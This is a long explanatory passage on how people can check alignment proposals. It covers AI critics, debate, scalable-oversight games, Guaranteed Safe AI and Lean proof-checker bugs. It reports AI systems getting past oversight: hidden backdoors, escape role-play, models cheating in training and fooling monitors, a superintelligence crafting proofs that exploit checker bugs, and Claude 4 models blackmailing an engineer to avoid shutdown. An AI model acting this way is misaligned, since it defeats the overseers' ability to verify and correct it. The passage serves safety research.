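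Planted errors can be unnatural, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) points out, so errors that researchers made by accident are a better test. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real cases in which a paper's code did not match the method it described. The best models found 46.7% of them. *Dude* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 found 64.1%, and that a system of several cooperating AI agents found 82.6%, with about 4% of its reports wrong. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 errors in proofs that had led to corrections or retractions, and estimates that a single pass by a model would have caught more than half of them before submission.

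People had already noticed even these real errors, but a reviewer cares most about the ones people have missed. AI critics do find some of those. According to NeurIPS (2026), 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical papers said Google's tool had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. In another project, experts translated 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal into a formal language and reviewed the translations. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI models then found mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. But nobody can calculate a miss rate from these finds, because the number of remaining errors is unknown.

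### False alarms

A critic's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a critic that objected to everything would catch every flaw. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both. A GPT-5.6 model looked for mistakes in short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the programs had passed some visible tests, but the defective ones failed other tests hidden from the critic. Over eight readings, the critic flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once.

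Suppose half the programs are defective. A program that the critic flags is then about 65% likely to be defective, and one that it never flags in eight readings is still about 45% likely to be defective, so a reviewer learns very little when the critic flags nothing. These defects were harder than average to find because they had survived the visible tests, but any flaws left in a proposal that people have tested and repaired many times would also have survived many tests.

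Dong also looked at the 57 defective programs that three families of models never flagged. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of them, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do. If they are right, many of these misses come from unclear specifications rather than the critics' lack of skill. A company that leaves its safety guarantee vague can expect its critics to miss flaws for the same reason, however skilled they are.

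A stricter critic usually misses fewer flaws but rejects more correct work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried twelve sets of instructions on a small model that had to find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest instructions, the model caught 108. With all twelve sets combined, it caught 137, but some sets led it to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues noticed that models often missed a gap because they filled it in themselves while reading. One of the best instructions uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. A reviewer could use the same instruction on an alignment proposal.

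In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. A person who checked some of these reports for 30 articles found that some were wrong and others identified only minor errors. Two looked plausible but were too complex for the checker to be sure.

### Finding a flaw and confirming it

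Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it, because finding it requires searching the whole proposal. In the research-code study, before testing any models, Baumgärtner and Gurevych had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 check every suspected mismatch from a description, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro later had to find the same mismatches without the descriptions, it found fewer than half. This comparison makes confirmation look somewhat easier than it is, because the study kept only mismatches that somebody could verify.

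People benefit from the same difference. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. They checked 316 of its reports by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Reviewers at leading conferences and journals had let all of these mistakes through. The system caught only 60% of 90 errors that the researchers planted.

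So a critic that is right most of the time can help a reviewer a lot while still missing many flaws. But even a correct report helps only if the reviewer can confirm it. The doctors in the medicine example could not easily confirm a warning about liver damage by an unknown mechanism, and a more capable critic might find more flaws of that kind. Debate is meant to reduce such a warning to something the doctors can check.

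### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. One system answers a question and the other attacks the answer. They narrow their disagreement to a single point that the judge can check, and the system that was right about that point wins. The researchers hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, so that systems trained to win would learn to be honest.

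*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. An AI system submits a large change to a program and claims that it works. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system defends the function line by line. The opponent picks a line that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code) and claims that the library behaves differently. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

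Debate can greatly reduce how much of an argument the judge has to check. If an argument has about a million steps and the opponent can always tell which half contains the error, 20 rounds of halving lead to the faulty step, and the judge reads only that step.

Debate also helps with claims that have no short proof. To prove that White can win from some position in a board game, you have to deal with every reply Black might make. But if both players are perfect, you can find out from a single game. The claim that a proposal has no flaw is similar, because it has to hold in every situation an opponent might choose to attack. In the theory of computation, a quick judge who reads written evidence can settle NP problems. If the same judge listens to two debaters with unlimited computing power, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve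 with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time, and it is believed to be much larger than NP.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and called for tests with real people and ordinary language as soon as possible.

### An error that neither side can locate

Debate is an alignment proposal, and people found a serious flaw in it by trying it out. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates, often about physics problems, in which people played the debaters and the judge. The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this in a debate between AI systems, the rules could require saving a copy of a system when it makes a statement.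 The opponent could then question this copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate and so can't adjust its answers to fit.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for another trick, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is correct. The honest debater knows there must be an error because the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows which step is wrong.

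A debater can argue for an answer, right or wrong, by choosing a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that they can argue for almost anything.

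Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and that would take far too much computing. Splitting the ranges further leads to the same difficulty. A judge might see through this example because the honest argument is so much simpler, but in the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike.

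Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, the judge has to check 500 for an even chance of finding it. Demanding that the opponent locate the error doesn't work either. A dishonest opponent can insist that a long, complicated, honest argument must have an error somewhere, and the judge can't distinguish this from an honest opponent who can't find the error in a flawed one.

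The 2018 theorem was correct, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know which half of an argument contained the error. Irving and others had recognised years before the experiments that real debaters might not be able to tell. The experiments showed that people could frequently construct arguments whose errors were this hard to locate, without needing a rare kind of question. A reviewer who had read only the theory could easily have treated the problem as a rare exception.

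Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate is trustworthy only if the argument is short enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors would make it fail. They thought people could not justify many important decisions with such arguments. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

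### Repairing debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would take away much of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

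Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 repair, still narrows the debate to smaller claims but no longer requires anyone to locate the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she says "too low", she gains 1 minus Bob's probability if the claim is true and loses Bob's probability if it is false.

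Suppose Alice offers 100 claims of which exactly one is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.99. If Alice picks one and says "too low", her average gain is:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high", so Bob can maintain that the conclusion is false without knowing where the error is. Alice also gets a reward at the start for an answer that agrees with Bob's estimate of the truth. Since she can't gain from his uncertainty, she does best by answering honestly.

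(This example leaves out the later rounds, in which the rules also reward Alice for catching Bob contradicting his earlier estimates.)

Now suppose that all 100 claims are true, Alice knows this, and Bob is the dishonest one. He can give the same probabilities and still insist that the conclusion is false. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging one, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion.

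To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is stable. This means that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. A chain of 100 claims that must all be true has a ρ of 100. Suppose instead that 40 of 60 studies found that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the favourable studies lost their majority. If those ten are random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being among them, so ρ is 4.

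The number of training debates needed before honesty earns a noticeably better reward grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that power is 64 for the drug studies and a million for the chain.

The method rejects any argument that isn't stable, even if it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a flawed one, but this could make the method useless for many alignment proposals. An argument whose 50 steps must all hold has a ρ of 50. Backup safeguards would help. If a proposal has three working safeguards and any one of them would be enough, ρ is only 1, because the conclusion fails only when all three do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could hand the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker and debate the rest.

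Their guarantee also applies to questions on average, not to every question. Under their assumptions, training produces the right answer with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε, where ε measures how closely training must meet the conditions. If ε is 0.1%, up to one answer in 200 could be wrong. That would be excellent for most purposes, but a company that asks whether its superintelligence is safe cares whether that particular answer is right. The guarantee also requires that the debaters know whether the smaller claims are true and that the human judgements at the end are right.

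The main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because the definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the others instead of the probability of each claim by itself. The researchers who wrote the preprint knew the subject as well as anyone, but they missed this flaw in their own proposal for catching flaws. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

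Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend experiments with language models but don't report any. Earlier experiments on simpler forms of debate gave some encouraging results, mostly with language models as judges. Human judges bring further problems, which *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies using debate speeches that vary in style but keep the same facts and conclusions.

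### Four games between unequal players

Critics and debates both let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, and it matters how much weaker the judge can be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They expressed ability as an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. The probability that a guard rated G beats an opponent rated H is:

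1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent wins one game in eleven. Every model had a general rating, based on people's votes about which of two models gave the better answer. It also had separate ratings as guard and as opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues could then estimate how well a guard would do against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher.

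| Game | What the guard has to do | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The debates barely helped at this gap. Debate had by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew, and the rate for debate approached 50%.

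The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the guards, mainly because stronger attackers produced more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to detect than one from a weak model.

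### Climbing in small steps

A common plan for overseeing superintelligence avoids large capability gaps by having people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, which then helps to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table already reflect this plan, because they are for the number of steps that gives the best result.

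Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose a guard and an opponent with the same general rating are evenly matched in some game, and the final system is 400 points above the first guard. A single check across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time. Splitting the gap into many tiny steps would be worse still, because even a check with no gap fails half the time, and ten such checks all succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

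The plan works better if the game favours the guard. If the guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent with the same general rating, a single check of the final system succeeds 50% of the time. Using two steps of 200 points raises the overall success rate to 58%, with each step succeeding 76% of the time, but using four steps lowers it to 52%. With an 800-point advantage, the overall rate is 91% for one step and 94% for two.

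So the size of the steps matters less than whether a checker can reliably beat a system of its own level, because adding more generations can't make up for a checker that loses to its equals. A company using this approach should first measure how reliably its checker wins, then look for ways to improve its odds, such as giving it more time, better tools or simpler designs to check.

These calculations are rough. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and used the fitted ratings to estimate results for longer sequences. The models dated from early 2025, and they deceived the guards because their prompts told them to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The percentages could therefore be far too high or too low for current systems, though the effect of multiplying the steps would remain.

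The multiplication also assumes that the checks are independent, and they may not be. If people approve a system that secretly has the wrong aims and use it to check the next one, it could approve a successor with the same aims, and people would then learn nothing from later checks. Even honest checkers could share a blind spot, so every generation could miss the same flaw. But a later, more capable checker might notice what an earlier one missed, which would help as long as it is honest and people can still confirm what it reports and undo the mistake.

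Checks also have to keep working for as long as companies build new systems. If there is one check a month and each has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure reaches 50% after 69 months.

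## Proving a proposal safe and checking the proof

People and AI critics may miss a flaw in a proposal because none of them thought of it. A mathematical proof can rule out every failure of a certain kind, including those nobody has imagined.

Suppose the medicine company has a machine that dispenses drugs, and a short program limits each dose. If somebody requests 50 milligrams or less, the program outputs the request unchanged, and if they request more, it outputs 50. A request is a 64-bit number, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible requests, and testing a billion per second would take 585 years. Proving that the output never exceeds 50 takes only two steps. If the request is at most 50, the output equals the request, so it is at most 50 too. If the request is larger, the output is exactly 50. No request makes the program output 51, so a superintelligence couldn't find one, however much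 more capable than humans it is.

But the proof doesn't show that 50 milligrams is a safe dose, or that the machine dispenses the amount the program outputs. Most disagreements about proving AI systems safe concern gaps like these.

People write formal proofs in a language so exact that a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows the rules of a logic. Recent AI work mostly uses the proof checker Lean. Only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, has to be correct for people to trust the results. The rest of Lean helps people and AI models write proofs, and mistakes there shouldn't matter because the kernel checks the finished proof.

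### Guaranteed Safe AI

Builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to show that their designs meet strict safety standards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of dangerous AI systems to do the same, and they don't think testing can show that a system meets such standards. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

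Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines exactly which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the medicine company, the world model would describe how a compound spreads through the body and what it does to each organ over 30 years. The specification might require the chance of serious liver damage to be below one in 100,000. The superintelligence would have to submit a proof with every drug plan, and the company would reject any plan whose proof failed. The doctors would judge the world model and the specification instead of plans they could never have written, and they could do so before the superintelligence wrote anything.

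This arrangement also has the big advantage that nobody has to prove anything about the superintelligence itself, which can remain a black box as long as somebody verifies its outputs. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls proofs about the learned model itself a "nonstarter", because even the best methods took a lot of resources for toy models doing toy problems.

### Modelling the world

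Critics of the programme object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They expect the programme to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Thirty years of monthly steps makes n 360, so if ε is 0.1%, the company can be only about 70% confident that a proved guarantee holds. To be 99% confident, it would need an ε of about one in 36,000. It would also have to know ε, and it has no obvious way to estimate how often its model leaves out a mechanism that no doctor knows about.

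They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't check. Dalrymple and colleagues want models that people can inspect, so they rank a black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale. A model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one derived rigorously from the laws of physics ranks higher still. Even perfect physics wouldn't be enough for the medicine company, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

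People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever happens. But hardly any useful drug can be proved safe if the range includes a doctor who prescribes ten times the right dose. And if the range leaves out a doctor persuaded by a cleverly written plan to do something dangerous, the proof won't cover the risk that the company overlooked in the first place.

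Their last reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This may be the best argument for the programme. A reviewer can ask a liver expert whether a written assumption is true, which is much easier than guessing what the company has assumed. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, and people may examine it less carefully once they hear somebody has proved the system safe.

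### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. Whether a piece of advice harms someone can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Enforcing a rule that the system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes, which is the same problem as the diamond in the vault.

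For many systems, they would use a narrower specification that fits the task. A specification for a self-driving car could cover collisions and traffic law, and one for automated medical research could limit how much damage a molecule may do. They also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has less reason to keep optimising. In the medicine company's original scoring program, no score counted as enough, so there was always a reason to look for a higher-scoring plan.

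A limit on liver damage doesn't prevent kidney damage, though. If the superintelligence searches for the most effective drug within the limit, it may well find one that does harm the specification doesn't mention, much as it would get around a list of banned compounds. The top level of their scale is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. That would rule out such harms, but nobody knows how to write one.

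### Cheaper proofs

AI models have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2024. As late as December 2025, Rute (2025) complained on a forum for Lean users that AI-written proofs often didn't compile. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Anthropic has produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long.

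People are also using these methods on software that matters to the public. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes Signal Shot, a project to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. One partner is Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation. Tegmark also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Most of this progress has been on the verifier. Mathematicians and programmers can define exactly what they want to prove, but a drug company would need a better model of the liver, which easier proofs don't provide. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) suggests a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Checking the question can be surprisingly difficult.

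### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance. But this version is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

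That mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and probably notice why. It's more dangerous to write a statement that is easier to prove than the one you meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, did this deliberately with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the even number with a condition that uses this subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20.

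Six different checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it does establish the statement that Karazoupis gave them. But when he tested 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, 3 + 3 equaled the target only once. More checkers cannot catch this kind of flaw, because it is in the statement itself.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the company's world model implies both that a drug leaves the body within a day and that it doesn't. The first assumption makes the claim "the drug leaves the body within a day or it is harmless" true. The second rules out the first half of that claim, so the drug must be harmless. The same steps would prove every drug harmless. Rute warned that something as simple as inconsistent assumptions placed before the theorem could make an AI-written proof look believable, but said that such tricks had been rare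 so far.

A careful expert would quickly catch the error about Fermat, but other statements depend on far more code. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement are in about 5,600 lines of code, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

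That reasoning works for a famous theorem, because an accidental mistake in stating it usually makes the statement false, and then nobody can prove it. It is much weaker if the author of the proof also writes the specification and wants something provable. A superintelligence that drafted its own safety specification could choose one that was true and easy to prove but didn't protect anyone.

A reviewer also has to check which claims the proof covers. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a similar case from December. OpenAI's papers include the result that there are infinitely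 many exotic four-dimensional spheres, but the proof that Lean accepted covers only one such sphere.

The written explanation can also differ from the proof that the checker accepted. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The argument was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its translation, and Lean accepted the proof. A reader could wrongly take that as confirmation of the original argument.

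Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. In a safety proof, such a mismatch would matter mainly because reviewers read the written explanation to find out what the proof depends on. They could spend months testing an assumption that the checked proof doesn't use and never examine one that it does.

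### Code that the proof doesn't cover

Even when a proof establishes the right statement, it may cover only part of a system. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back. (By itself, that theorem would also hold for a program that never compressed anything.)

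*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The author gave a Claude agent the code without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program nearly 106 million times on altered and malformed files and found no memory errors in the proved code. Claude, which still didn't know about the proofs, called the program one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

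But the agent found two bugs in code the proof did not cover. One was in the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could have a stated size of several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the runtime's size calculation exceeded the largest 64-bit number and wrapped around to a small one, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The program could then write far past the end of that memory. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

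The post compares this with 2011 work on compilers by Yang and colleagues, who found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes of the compiler CompCert but did find some in its unverified front end. So proofs seem to work very well where people use them. But a capable attacker will look for flaws in the parts that no proof covers, and an alignment proposal has many of these, including the computer chips, the laboratory and the staff.

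The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes three gaps as substantial difficulties: between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example of the second gap. In Lean's logic, a text operation gave an empty result for an extreme input, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

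The proof used an optional shortcut that trusts compiled code, and Lean's kernel was not at fault. The shortcut appears as an extra axiom when you ask Lean to list the axioms behind a proof. Rute thinks every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A reviewer can get this list in seconds, and should treat each unusual entry as an assumption the proof depends on.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

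The proof checker may also be wrong. In early 2026 a researcher using Claude found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, another widely used checker. Any one of them could be used to prove any statement, since anything follows from a contradiction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a roughly week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

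When Lean's kernel processes certain complicated definitions, it builds a simplified version. It dropped parts of the original definition that made no difference to the simplified version without checking them, so an invalid expression could hide there. Nanoda did check those parts, but because of an unrelated bug, it didn't check a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof contained an invalid expression that the old version of nanoda would accept, so it got past both checkers.

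Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a small example and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. De Moura describes the Lean bug as a mistake in the program, not in the logic it implements. In their release notes of 28 July 2026, Lean's developers advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update both checkers.

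It was one of several such bugs that summer. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe an earlier one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to search Lean's kernel for more bugs. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers fixed at least eight problems that could have made Lean accept a false theorem.

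The bugs differed in seriousness. Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a tool called Comparator, which compares the proved statement with one that the user already trusts, and checks the proof separately from the code that produced it. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 indicate that several of the bugs couldn't get past Comparator, but that the Collatz bug and one other could, unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. Exploiting these bugs generally took a deliberately constructed proof, so a mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to run into one. A superintelligence whose proposals had to pass Lean might construct such a proof on purpose.

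### How much a second checker helps

Independent checkers can still help despite the Collatz case, because Kumar's proof needed two different bugs and would have failed if either checker had been up to date. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes Selsam had found by the beginning of August. Nanoda did less well later that month.

| Problem in Lean | Fixed in 2026 | Did nanoda accept a false proof too? |
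|---|---|---|
| The kernel skipped part of some definitions (Collatz) | 28 July | Only an older version |
| The order of earlier checks could change a later result | 21 August | No |
| The kernel mishandled expressions that it couldn't fully simplify | 21 August | Yes |
| A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | 21 August | No |

Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 report that nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the kernel in the third case. This looks like a correlated error, which sometimes happens when programmers implement the same difficult rules. Copying code makes such errors more likely. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its author had ported that part from Lean's kernel, though Lean's developers believe it did not have the August bug that affected nanoda.

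Extra checkers also help less against a better attacker. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in any one checker, and the chances are independent. The attacker then has a 1% chance of fooling two checkers and a one-in-a-million chance of fooling six. An attacker with a 90% chance against each would fool all six 53% of the time. The attacker would also have to combine the bugs in a single proof, which makes success less likely than these numbers suggest, but mistakes shared between checkers would make it more likely. Six checkers may therefore do little to stop a superintelligence, even though they provide excellent protection against ordinary attackers.

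For that reason it's also important to remove the bugs. One way is to have strong AI models attack the checkers before anyone relies on them, as OpenAI did. Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 list checks the developers have added to the kernel, including one that rechecks rules the kernel generates for itself. Before August, the kernel installed those rules without rechecking them.

Another way is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to do this with lean4lean. Their proof doesn't yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug, and de Moura says they would have found the bug when they tried to finish that part. Kumar's own company uses a checker called Candle that already has a correctness proof. Such a proof still depends on a specification and on the hardware, but it leaves a reviewer much less to examine.

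### A $256 bet

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed Lean proof could survive expert attention. One of them, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, bet that this would happen within a year. For that side to win, an AI-written proof would have to pass Comparator and attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and people would have to take at least 48 hours to find its flaw. The flaw could be a subtle mistake in the statement or a bug in Lean.

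This specialist expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because a computer can score the results. Such training has often produced models that cheat, and a model that learned to fool both Lean and the company's monitoring might also fool human experts. Some of the bugs OpenAI reported may even have been found because a model was cheating during training.

The other specialist reviews code for Lean's mathematics library. He also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks the Lean community would notice. An attack usually needs unusual commands that people can search for. Comparator also reduces a proof to a file that can't run any code, so experts can safely inspect it in many ways. The false Collatz proof easily failed one such inspection, because writing its malformed definition as ordinary Lean code produced an error. He worries more about a small exploit in an enormous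 proof, and admits he has thought less about misleading statements.

He may be most likely to lose because of misleading statements. Lean has a limited number of places where a bug could occur, but every large new theory needs thousands of lines of definitions, and people have to judge whether those definitions mean what they should.

The bet runs until September 2027 and appears unsettled. The Collatz proof came too early to count, and reviewers could see the cheat. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach wouldn't count either, because he revealed the trick himself. The terms also require somebody to find the flaw eventually. If an AI wrote a false proof so good that nobody ever found the flaw, the optimist would win, and the $256 would go to a charity of his choice.

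## Testing a proposal on weaker AI systems

No one has proved whether the medicine company's training method would produce a model that aims for good drug plans. The company could get some evidence by testing the method on existing models, which are too weak to do much damage if it fails. If every plan these models write is harmless, how far this result applies to a superintelligence depends on what else changes as the system becomes more capable.

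### Why a good result may not carry over

A weak model may compare too few plans to find one that the scoring program overrates. If the program overrates one plan in a million and the weak model compares 1,000 plans before submitting one, a hundred trials cover 100,000 plans and have only about a 10% chance of including an overrated one. A superintelligence that compares ten million plans would find about ten. A hundred harmless plans from the weak model are therefore almost no evidence that the superintelligence's plans would be harmless.

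Tests on a weaker model can also miss risks that come from new abilities. A model that writes clumsily can't persuade the doctors who read its plan, so testing it doesn't show whether a more persuasive model could get them to accept a flawed plan.

Something like this has already happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training meant to make those models harmless consisted of chats with a user. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once the models could act through tools such as email. The researchers also considered whether other training had encouraged the blackmail. They think a gap in the safety training is the main explanation, partly because the behaviour became rarer with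 further training.

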